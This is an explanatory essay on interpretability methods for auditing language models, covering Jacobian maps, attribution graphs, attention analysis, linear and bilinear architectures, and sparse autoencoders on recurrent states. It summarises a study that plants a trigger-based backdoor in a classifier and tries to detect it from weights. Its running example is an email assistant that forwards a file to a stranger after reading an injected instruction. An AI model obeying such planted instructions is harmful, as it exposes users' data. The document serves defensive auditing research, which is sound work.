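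*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends this to a complete transformer. It relies on the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how fast each output number changes as each input number changes. Multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives the output for a linear function without a constant term, but not for most nonlinear functions. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. For an input of 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76, but the slope is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18. If the sigmoid is held fixed at 0.881 while the slope is calculated, the slope is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output of 1.76.

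The method does this at every nonlinear step by "detaching" a number, which means the software treats it as a constant when calculating slopes. This doesn't change the model's output.

1. In each normalisation layer, which divides a vector by a measure of its size, it detaches the divisor.
2. In each MLP layer, it detaches the nonlinear factor of the activation function, as in the SiLU example.
3. In each attention layer, it detaches the attention weights and leaves only the path through the values.

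The remaining path from input to output is linear. The software then calculates one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and the model's final vector is

$$y=\sum_i J_i^+\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is now the vector that the model looked up for token $i$ at the very start. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each of these matrices has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The construction needs linear layers without added constants, which many open models have.

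The tests compared the sum with the model's output for prompts such as "The bridge out of Marin is the". On Qwen 3 14B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, the detached matrices reproduced the output almost perfectly, while the ordinary Jacobian gave very different results. The largest components of the matrices were often readable. On the input side they corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and on the output side to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

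Golden, who devised the method, distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that explain how the model computes them, and places the detached Jacobian in the second group. The tiny reconstruction error is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because for any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/(x^\top x)$ maps $x$ to $y$ exactly without explaining how the model computed $y$. The small error shows that the algebra and the code are right, but not that the resulting shares are informative. Likewise, the shares in linear attention are exact, but that alone doesn't make them informative.

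A small steering experiment comes closer to answering that question. Golden took the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed their output into the same layer during other prompts. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrices evidently contain something about the concept, although the published pilot has only three examples.

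The method has two practical limits for auditing the email assistant. The matrices change greatly even for inputs close to the prompt that produced them, so they can't predict what the model would have done without a suspicious sentence. They also take a lot of compute. Eight tokens took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 on Qwen 3 14B. A version that needs less compute, and finds only the strongest component for each token, reached just over 400 tokens, far fewer than forty emails would contain.

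### Attribution graphs and lookups

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which uses frozen attention to explain single responses of an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them with features that people can more easily name. For a given prompt, it then fixes the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from the model's own run. This makes each feature's direct effect on a later feature linear, so the method can calculate it and draw it as an arrow in an attribution graph. A path through the graph might lead from a feature for a word in the prompt, through intermediate features, to the predicted token.

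The approximation in such a graph comes from the transcoder. Freezing the attention adds no error for that prompt, which supports the view that MLP layers are the harder obstacle. However, the original graphs add up all the routes through the attention heads between two features, so a reader cannot tell from an arrow which heads carried the information.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) argue in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that attention and MLP layers both select from a list of values. An attention head's softmax weights select among the tokens' values, and an MLP layer's neuron activations select among the rows of its second matrix. Their method, UNPACK, keeps all the selections fixed as they were in one run and sends credit backward from the predicted token. At an attention head, it first divides the credit among the earlier tokens according to what each supplied. It then splits each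 token's credit into equal thirds for the components that built the value, the key and the query. At an MLP layer, it sends the credit to the components that activated the neurons.

Unlike Golden's map, which stops at the attention weights, UNPACK also credits the components that helped produce the scores behind those weights. The equal thirds are a convention, though Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other choices.

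UNPACK scores how strongly each component of a model feeds later layers. To check these scores, the researchers cut the connections in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in prediction quality was between 0.72 and 0.96. They also tested UNPACK on a known circuit in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should answer "Alice", and earlier work had identified 26 heads that produce this answer. For three connections that earlier work had established by patching, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95 per cent of cases, with a median rank of third or better.

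It also gave a lot of credit to components in the first layer, whether or not the prompt contained the task. Chen and colleagues could identify these components only by comparing each prompt with a matched control. On the controls, components known to matter in some later layers appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often. An auditor using such scores therefore needs a second prompt to find out which credited components matter for the behaviour.

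### Why the model attended where it did

The usual objection to frozen attention is that it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. Suppose the email assistant copied the stranger's address from message 23. With the attention weights fixed, the attribution correctly traces the address to message 23, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that address rather than a colleague's address in message 12, which is what the auditor is investigating.

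Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice questions in *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic. The model has to attend to one of the answers, and all the interesting logic is in how it chooses which one. They call this the biggest remaining question about attention.

They found the question hard to answer. They trained pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys, and tried to rebuild a head's attention pattern from the matches between paired features. With the simplest kind of feature, they struggled to reproduce the patterns faithfully while keeping the number of active features small. In almost every variant, about a thousand features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. These features handled induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of something and copies what came after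 it. The induction features were often readable, and one dealt only with surnames.

The same update weakens the claim that people can read softmax weights directly. Jermyn and colleagues found that an attention feature is often spread over several heads. They trained a model of an attention layer, with 100,000 features that could each use any mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They also found signs that features extend across layers. So one head's weights may show only part of a pattern, as a single neuron's activation does. They described all these findings as preliminary.

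Later work has made progress with the scores that go into the softmax. Leaving aside scaling and the adjustment for token positions, a score is a product of two linear functions of the residual stream. If the stream at the current token is a sum of features $f_a$, and at the earlier token a sum of features $g_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$q_t^\top k_i=\sum_{a,b} f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,g_b$$

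An auditor could then find, for example, that the score was high because "needs a recipient" at one token matched "is an email address" at the other. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through such interactions and add them to attribution graphs. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the small set of features, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend to a particular token. The forum post *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports reconstructing attention patterns accurately with fewer features than the best ordinary sparse autoencoders for the same layers.

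Explaining why a model attends to a particular token is still an unsolved problem, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) says researchers lack the tools to do it. The paper identifies features for categories of words and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together. Its method can also calculate how much of an attention score these features leave unexplained.

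### Whether linear attention makes the choice easier to explain

The same question arises in another form for a linear layer. Its weights depend on queries and keys, which Sieber and colleagues write as the same kind of matrix products for softmax attention, Gated DeltaNet and the other designs they compare. A formula that takes the keys as given does not explain why the key for an address in message 23 matched the query.

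Plain linear attention does have one advantage here. It has no exponential, so the terms for the feature pairs add up directly to the token's weight. In softmax attention they add up to a score, and the exponential then turns that sum into a product of their effects on the weight. A feature pair that adds 1 to the score multiplies the token's weight, relative to the other tokens, by about 2.7.

The delta rule gives up much of this advantage, because a token's weight then also depends on the keys of all the tokens after it. With full-strength writes, no decay and only two later tokens, the weight of the first token is

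$$w_1=k_1^\top q-(k_1^\top k_2)(k_2^\top q)-(k_1^\top k_3)(k_3^\top q)+(k_1^\top k_2)(k_2^\top k_3)(k_3^\top q)$$

Each additional token doubles the number of terms, so 20 later tokens produce over a million. The backward sweep calculates the total without listing them, but an auditor explaining the total in terms of features must account for the chains. When keys barely overlap, most terms are negligible and the explanation becomes simple again.

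Softmax weights also depend on the other tokens, but only through the shared total that divides them all. That total cancels in a comparison between two tokens:

$$\log\frac{a_{t,i}}{a_{t,j}}=\frac{q_t^\top k_i-q_t^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

An auditor needs only two attention scores to explain why a softmax head gave more weight to the address in message 23 than to the one in message 12, whatever else the prompt contains. In linear attention with the delta rule, a token that comes after both messages can change their relative weights.

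In Qwen models, the convolution and the nonlinear function before the delta rule also prevent a simple decomposition into a sum over feature pairs, unless the auditor holds more values fixed. The auditor must also explain why a gate erased information from one part of the text and kept information from another. A deployed delta-rule layer is therefore probably harder to analyse than a softmax layer when the auditor wants to know why the model drew on particular parts of the text.

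### Tools and experience

The remaining argument for softmax attention is that researchers have studied it for longer. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework for it in 2021, and the circuit that Chen and colleagues used as a check comes from the same line of work. Researchers need known circuits like this one to test new methods, because otherwise they can't tell a correct explanation from a merely plausible one. Free software now produces attribution graphs for open models, and an auditor with a deadline would reasonably prefer a model that these tools have already worked on.

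This advantage comes from past effort, so it could shrink as researchers study recurrent layers. One LessWrong commenter thought any interpretability plan that relied on architectures staying the same would probably fail. Models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 already use delta-rule layers, so auditors will have to examine them whichever design they prefer. Some of the experience should carry over, since freezing weights works on any layer that outputs a weighted sum of values, and DeltaTrace already handles both kinds of layer.

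## The case for removing nonlinearity from the whole network

Frozen attention weights and saved gates describe only one run of a model, whether it uses softmax or linear attention. A third group of researchers therefore considers the choice of attention secondary as long as MLP layers, gates and normalisation remain nonlinear. They want to build every layer from multiplications and sums, so that an auditor doesn't need to freeze anything.

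### From activation functions to products

The proposal for language models originated in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023). MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues had mostly set aside, hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Sharkey attributed the difficulty of interpreting these layers to their activation function. ReLU, a common one, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, which is equivalent to multiplying each entry of the vector $Wx$ by one or zero. In general, the only way to find out which entries are multiplied by zero is to run the layer whose behaviour we are trying to explain.

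A bilinear layer has no activation function. It multiplies two linear functions of its input:

$$y=D\,(Lx\odot Rx)$$

$L$, $R$ and $D$ are learned matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector that multiplies $Rx$ is now $Lx$, a linear function of the input. Many current models use an MLP called SwiGLU, which differs only by applying SiLU to $Lx$ first. Anthropic's SoLU activation was an earlier attempt to make MLP layers more readable, but it kept a nonlinear function of each neuron.

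Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, in which $D$ leaves its input unchanged and

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(3,2)$, $Lx$ is $(3,5)$ and $Rx$ is $(2,1)$, so the output is $(6,5)$. In general, the first output is $x_1x_2$ and the second is $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and a square table can hold the weights:

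$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y_k=x^\top B_k\,x$$

We split the weight of $x_1x_2$ evenly between two cells because the order of the factors makes no difference. The two tables together form a third-order tensor, a 2 × 2 × 2 block of numbers with one index for the output and two for the inputs. This tensor determines the layer's output for every possible input. Appending a constant 1 to the input also allows linear terms and offsets.

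### Reading a layer from its weights

An auditor who cares about one direction $u$ in the output can add up the tables in the proportions that $u$ gives, which produces a single symmetric table $Q$. Any such table breaks up into eigenvectors $v_i$, which are at right angles to each other, and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$u^\top y=x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

For the first output in the example, the eigenvectors are $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(0.71,-0.71)$, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The input $(3,2)$ gives $6.25-0.25=6$. The input $(3,0)$ gives $2.25-2.25=0$, because the output is nonzero only when both inputs are nonzero, like a logical "and". We can work this out from the weights, without any data.

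Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied the method to image classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For each digit, they took the direction that raises its score and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues mattered, and keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. Separate training runs produced similar leading eigenvectors.

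Two of their tests resemble audits. In models trained without added noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. Without running the model or optimising anything, the researchers used this pattern to build masks that made the classifier misread digits. They also took a task from a public interpretability challenge in which the correct label depends on how similar an image is to one hidden target. A single eigenvector revealed the target. Earlier solvers needed the training data and a hint, but they worked on the challenge's original network, to which the eigenvector method does not apply.

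The evidence from language models is less direct. In a 6-layer model of 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found a feature that responds to negation. When earlier layers favour a word such as "bad" and the current token is "not", the feature pushes the prediction towards words such as "good". It has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and works like the "and" in the example above. On inputs where the feature was active, the two corresponding eigenvectors alone predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit. In a broader test that included models of 162 and 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most active features.

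In deep models, however, someone has to supply the method with meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis no longer uses only the model's weights. The results also depended on how long they trained the autoencoder. When they trained one 16 times longer on a layer of the largest model, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed.

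### Tensor transformers

Softmax attention still stands between the MLP layers of these models. A tensor transformer replaces it too, usually with bilinear attention. Each head calculates two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two dot products:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t^\top k_i)(q_t'^\top k_i')\,v_i$$

The weights need not be positive or sum to one. Each term multiplies two queries, two keys and a value, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5 in the token vectors.

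Bilinear attention is a form of linear attention. The product of its two dot products equals a single dot product between a longer query and a longer key. The longer query contains every product of an entry of $q_t$ with an entry of $q_t'$, and the longer key is built the same way from the two original keys. A layer can therefore sum the past into a recurrent state. But if each original key has 128 entries, the longer key has 16,384, and the state would hold about 2.1 million numbers per head, 128 times as many as in plain linear attention.

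Gated DeltaNet, the memory that developers use in large hybrids, is not a natural first step towards a tensor transformer. Its gates are not polynomials. Even if they were linear, each new token would multiply the old state by further functions of the input, so the degree of the polynomial would grow with the length of the text, whereas bilinear attention has degree 5 however long the text is.

Normalisation is a further obstacle, because it is not polynomial either. Some small tensor models avoid it inside the network or, after training, divide by a constant that can be folded into a neighbouring matrix.

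### What the replacement costs in training

Replacing only the MLP layers with bilinear ones seems to reduce performance only slightly. In small models trained on stories, Pearce and colleagues found that a SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss (its average prediction error) with 6 per cent less data. With equal training time the difference vanished, because bilinear layers run faster. They also converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear layers by gradually flattening the sigmoid inside its SiLU function until it was constant. After training on 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control model, and the gap was still closing.

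Logan Riggs, an independent researcher, tested both replacements together in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), a LessWrong post. Riggs compared four models of about 500 million parameters, which combined SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and trained each on web text until its loss reached 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference, while bilinear attention performed slightly worse than softmax attention. The model with both bilinear components needed about 4 per cent more batches of data than the standard model with SwiGLU and softmax.

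The 4 per cent figure is measured in training steps, not hours. Softmax attention ran much faster in the experiment because it had optimised GPU code, but Riggs compared the models as if every step took the same time. In theory, bilinear attention needs less computation than softmax attention once the number of tokens in the text exceeds the square of the key size. For keys of 128 entries, that is 16,384 tokens (the post gives 1,600, apparently by mistake). The bilinear attention models also had about 10 per cent more parameters, which makes their result look better, but Riggs trained them with settings tuned for softmax attention, which put them at a disadvantage.

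Riggs's estimate ranges from 15 per cent worse to 10 per cent better than softmax attention. In earlier runs with models about the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor variants did much worse. Riggs suspects the borrowed settings were the cause and does not read the improvement at 500 million parameters as a trend. Two model sizes are too few to extrapolate to a frontier model, and Riggs doubts that developers would deploy tensor networks at that scale if the penalty were as high as 50 per cent. The experiment measured only loss, so it does not show whether bilinear attention shares the difficulties with exact recall that affect other forms of linear attention.

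Even these models were not pure tensor networks. Riggs explained in the comments that they normalised queries and keys, which means a small part of each model cannot be written as a tensor network.

### Comparing two whole models

Removing nonlinearity from the whole network would give an auditor a way to look for behaviour that no test prompt has triggered. The standard example is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, so an auditor without the trigger sees a normal model. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the suspect model with another version of it, using only the weights.

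Comparing weight matrices directly is unreliable because different weights can compute the same function. The product $x_1x_2$ needs one neuron in the example above, but two neurons that compute $(x_1+x_2)^2/4$ and $-(x_1-x_2)^2/4$ add up to the same result, and the symmetric tables are identical. Tensor similarity is the cosine between two such tensors, and it reaches 1 only if the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, the inner product of the tensors equals the average inner product of the two models' outputs over normally distributed random inputs, and it can be computed without sampling those inputs.

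They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers. To plant a backdoor, they then continued training with some images that carried a small black diamond and the label 9. The backdoor worked on 96 per cent of images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. They then grouped checkpoints by whether they came from before or after the attack. For each measure of similarity, they took the average similarity within each group and subtracted the average similarity between the groups. A larger difference means that the measure separates the two groups more clearly.

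| What the researchers compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Without the trigger, tensor similarity gives the strongest signal available, though directly comparing the weight matrices also gave some signal. An auditor would need a trustworthy earlier checkpoint and would not know in advance to look at the digit 9. The LessWrong post presenting the paper concedes the second point and suggests that attribution could find the affected digit. It also concedes that tensor similarity can show where two models differ but not what the difference is.

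The largest test used a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed distinct stages of training that the other measures did not clearly separate, but the researchers did not investigate what had changed between stages.

Depth also weakens the guarantee. For deep models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reorder the inputs only within each layer, because a full reordering would require building the entire tensor. For example, one network could calculate $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another does the same with $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. Both would output $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but the layer-by-layer calculation would give them a similarity of zero because their first layers have no product in common, which would be a false alarm for an auditor.

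A commenter on the post also worried that differences on nonsense could dominate the score, because most possible inputs to a language model are random strings. The post's author replied that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that the formula also allows a weighting based on a chosen dataset. A trigger may well be a nonsense string, but an auditor would have to separate it from many harmless differences. In a toy test with nine kinds of input, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which many of the weights had no influence on the answer.

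### Linear with respect to what?

John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that a transformer's residual stream is linear only in the layers' outputs. This challenges a common argument for trusting simple operations on a transformer's internals, which is that the stream is linear because it is a sum. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10, every later layer receives a different input and produces a different output, so the final stream is not the old one plus $v$ or plus some simple function of $v$. A network without a residual stream is also linear in its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the last output and weight 0 on all earlier ones.

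Hewitt blames mainly the nonlinearity in the MLP layers and the normalisation, which agrees with the diagnosis behind tensor transformers. But the note discusses standard transformers, and its question is just as awkward for bilinear ones. A bilinear layer is not linear in its input either. It is linear in each of two copies of the input, and both copies change together. Writing $B(x,z)$ for the layer with different vectors in the two places, the effect of adding $v$ is

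$$B(x+v,\,x+v)-B(x,x)=2B(x,v)+B(v,v)$$

The effect of adding a vector still depends on the input. In the two-dimensional example, adding $(1,0)$ to $(3,2)$ raises the first output by 2, but adding it to $(3,5)$ raises it by 5. The auditor gains an exact formula for that dependence, valid for a change of any size, with no neurons that suddenly switch on or off. Riggs makes a similar reply in the comments on the training experiment. The weights alone are enough to calculate how an added vector interacts with itself and with known directions from earlier layers, but calculating how it interacts with a particular prompt requires the prompt.

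Riggs also claims that a circuit in a tensor network keeps the same proportions when its input is scaled. This holds for a single bilinear layer without constants, where doubling the input multiplies every output by four. It fails once a residual connection adds the input back, because doubling $x$ in $x+B(x,x)$ doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

### How fast the terms multiply

The formula for one layer is short, but stacking layers multiplies the number of terms. Sharkey wrote out a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP as a sum over paths, taking the attention patterns as given. With $H$ heads, the sum has $(1+H)+(1+H)^2$ terms, or 182 for 12 heads. Sharkey left deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". By the same count, two layers have about 5.6 million terms and three have more than $10^{15}$.

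Including attention in the polynomial also raises its degree. A block with bilinear attention and a bilinear MLP has degree 10, so 12 blocks can reach degree $10^{12}$. A commenter told Riggs that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried something similar in 2022 without publishing it. Riggs took this work to be an attempt to split ordinary networks into terms of different order, and agreed that the approach would fail on tensor transformers for the same reason.

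Advocates reply that nobody has to list the terms. A person can calculate $(1+x)^{1000}$ for a given $x$ without expanding it, and the number of weights stored in a tensor network grows only in proportion to its depth. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses this compact form to simplify all the layers of a network together. Its algorithm measures how much each internal direction matters to the function the whole network computes, then discards the least important directions. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers, it removed about 70 per cent of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy.

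The remaining polynomial was much simpler than its possible degree of 8 suggests. In the first two bilinear layers, about 90 per cent of the total weight magnitude was in products with the constant 1, so these layers did little more than add up their inputs. Analysing each layer separately would have missed this. The network was slightly less accurate than its ReLU counterpart, at 85.4 against 87.3 per cent. The researchers expect deeper models to be harder to interpret comprehensively, and a three-layer network that recognises digits is weak evidence that a language model would simplify as much.

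The email assistant shows why a total is not enough. Suppose it forwarded the file because an instruction in message 23 combined with an address in message 12. In the simplest case, their joint contribution is a product, such as $3\times2=6$. Deleting either message removes all 6, so the two deletion effects add up to 12. The polynomial correctly assigns the 6 to the pair, but dividing it between the messages requires a convention, as it did for the joint terms in DeltaTrace. At higher degrees, the exact answer may involve hundreds of tokens at once.

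### Superposition in a polynomial network

Removing the activation functions does not remove superposition. Eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other, so they cannot separate all the features that overlap. Pearce and colleagues accept that an eigenvector may mix several meanings, especially when many eigenvalues are large.

Sharkey suggests that, instead of trying to list a layer's many features, an auditor might learn how the layer builds them from a smaller number of simple ones. A programmer can similarly understand a short program without examining every possible input, because the code is much smaller than the set of possible runs. Bilinear layers make this approach conceivable because each output feature is a sum over pairs of input features. Sharkey described this part of the argument as speculative, and the later work has not yet carried out the approach for a complete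 language model.

The post's author reports struggling to find a decomposition with meaningful parts. The method of Dooms and colleagues reduces the number of parts, but almost every part in one layer remains connected to almost every part in the next, which makes it hard to explain later features through earlier ones. Rotating the parts to reduce the number of connections helps only somewhat, because the parts must stay at right angles to each other. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) takes a theoretical approach. It defines measures of how faithful and how complex an explanation is, and a procedure for restructuring a model into simpler parts without changing its function.

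In *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes*, also from 2026, Riggs gives tensor networks a 40 per cent chance of solving interpretability completely, but says they have not done so yet. Riggs considers the difficulty conceptual, not one of performance. Researchers can now calculate almost anything about such a network, but they do not know how to define a feature, a circuit or simplicity. Riggs adds that training a model to satisfy such definitions, once they exist, could make it less efficient. The estimate of at most 15 per cent extra training time does not include that loss of efficiency.

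## Do the formulas predict what trained models do?

Ramesh's test on Kimi Linear confirmed the propagation rule to within a few parts per million, as long as later inputs stayed frozen. The test covered only the recurrent state, which affects the model's next word only after the layer reads it and all later layers process the result. In May 2026, Young's WriteSAE tested whether a short formula could predict the effect on the next word in a trained delta-rule model.

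### Features shaped like a write

A researcher can train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a recurrent state by flattening its 16,384 numbers into one vector. Each feature is then a vector of the same length and may mix many tokens' writes. Young wanted features that could replace a single write, so every WriteSAE feature is an outer product $p_iu_i^\top$. The key part $p_i$ and the value part $u_i$ have 128 entries each, so a feature needs only 256 numbers. Many other studies of recurrent models apply sparse autoencoders to the residual stream instead, as *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) does for a small Mamba model.

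Young ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each and trained a separate autoencoder on the states of each head studied. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features and used 32 at a time. It learned to reconstruct the whole state (minus its average), and nothing in the training singled out the newest write. In head 4 of layer 9, which Young studied most closely, only 316 features were active on the validation passages. One responded to punctuation beside the numerals in a list, and another to fragments of newly introduced names.

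Of these 316 features, 222 resembled the writes at the positions where they were active, though the typical cosine similarity was only 0.26. The other 94 barely resembled the writes.

### Replacing one write

The replacement test has three steps:

1. At a position where the autoencoder is active, take the feature with the largest coefficient.
2. Subtract the model's own write $\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$ from the state, add the feature multiplied by its coefficient, and let the model continue.
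3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Young repeated this with nothing in place of the write, and again with a random outer product that had the same coefficient as the feature. The feature changed the model's output less than deletion did at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. These are the median divergences for head 4 in three layers:

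| Layer | Feature | Deletion | Random outer product | Feature better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Across the 15 heads of layer 9 that had active features, the average success rate was 89.3 per cent and the lowest was 82.6 per cent, so the result does not depend on picking a favourable head.

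Replacing a write with a feature changes the model's output less than deleting the write does, but the change is still large. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the feature was more than 70 per cent of the divergence with deletion. In a related test at layer 9, deleting the write changed the model's most likely next token at 63 to 70 per cent of positions, and replacing it with a feature changed that token at about 40 per cent. A feature therefore reproduces some of the write's effect, but an auditor could not treat the two as interchangeable.

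The divergences in the table are also hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Young gives the median divergence for individual features as 0.0004 to 0.0007, then gives a pooled median of 0.40 without explaining why the pooled figure is hundreds of times larger. In a test on 20 passages, deleting the write wherever one of the 222 write-like features was active made the model's predictions worse by only 0.005 bits per token. Random writes of the same size made them worse by 0.226 bits. If deleting whole sets of writes has so little effect, it is surprising that deleting a single one shifts the output by about 1 nat, or 1.4 bits.

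The matrix-shaped features were unnecessary on this model. For comparison, Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state and extracted the strongest outer product from its reconstruction. This method beat deletion at 91.36 per cent of positions, compared with 91.25 per cent for WriteSAE. Young attributes the similar results to the gates, which fade old writes so quickly that one outer product dominates the state and either method finds it. Recurrent states in other hybrids also seem to have a simple structure. *SPARE* (2026) uses this structure to save memory by keeping only a few dominant directions of each head's state.

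Features that hardly resembled the writes replaced them successfully 89.0 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for the others. This would be surprising if a replacement works by imitating the write. It may be partly because such features have small coefficients and so do little harm. When Young scaled one of them up to the size of the model's own write, it caused about 13 times as much divergence as deletion. Write-like features scaled up the same way still did better than deletion.

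### From a change in the state to a token's score

The formula concerns a small change $\varepsilon\,p_iu_i^\top$ that somebody adds to the state at position $t_0$. It estimates how much the change raises or lowers the logit of one candidate token at a later position $t$:

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\Big(\prod_{s=t_0+1}^{t}\alpha_s\Big)\,(p_i^\top q_t)\,(u_i^\top z)$$

The product of the gates is the fraction of the change that remains, and $p_i^\top q_t$ measures how strongly the current query retrieves it. The vector $z$ represents the candidate token and starts as the token's row in the output embedding, the matrix the model uses to score its vocabulary. That row is as long as the residual stream, so the head's output matrix has to convert it to 128 entries. Young's formula omits this step, but the later editing tests include it. The paper also mixes two orientations of the state,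 so the letters here differ from the paper's. For example, if 0.37 of a change of size 1 remains, the query match is 0.5 and the token match is 2, the logit should rise by 0.37 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.37.

The formula keeps the gates from the exact propagation rule but drops the erasure, on the assumption that later keys are nearly at right angles to the change. But small amounts of erasure add up. If later tokens write at full strength under random keys of 128 entries, each removes on average 1/128 of the change, and only about 46 per cent remains after 100 tokens, before any fading by the gates. If a later token repeats the same key at full strength, it erases the change completely, while the formula still predicts an effect. An auditor can avoid this error with little extra computation by using the backward sweep, which includes the erasure and replaces the first two factors of the formula with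 $p_i^\top r_{t_0}$.

Computation after the layer is harder to include. The derivation in the paper's Appendix A initially contains the Jacobian $J$ from the head's output to the final residual stream. For small changes, the correct factor would apply $J$ to the value part before comparing it with the token. Young instead leaves the value part unchanged and puts the difference into a multiplier $G$, which also includes the gates.

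The Jacobian has to account for many effects, including some inside the layer itself, such as the normalisation Qwen models apply to each head's output after reading the state. This step also matters for *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026), which makes Qwen3.5 models forget faster by changing one number per recurrent head. Before the normalisation, the change guarantees that the contribution of each past write can only shrink, but the guarantee doesn't hold after it.

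Dividing a head's output by its length makes the size of an edit's effect depend on whatever else the head retrieved at that position. For example, the output $(3,4)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8)$ after division. Adding 3 to the first entry before dividing gives $(6,4)$, which becomes about $(0.83,0.55)$. The second entry falls by 0.25, although the edit did not touch it. The same edit would have far less effect on an output ten times as long. The divided output then passes through the output gate, the MLP layers and the remaining recurrent and softmax layers.

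The formula also captures only the effect that passes through the head's output at position $t$. But a changed state alters the head's output at every position from the edit onwards, and later layers can carry those changes to position $t$ through softmax attention or their own recurrent states.

### What the 0.98 measures

Young scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 if the formula does no better than always guessing the average effect, and negative if it does worse. The median was 0.98 over eight features at head 4 of layer 9. A larger check covered 50 features and four edit sizes, with 500 prompts for each of the 200 combinations, and every combination scored above 0.95.

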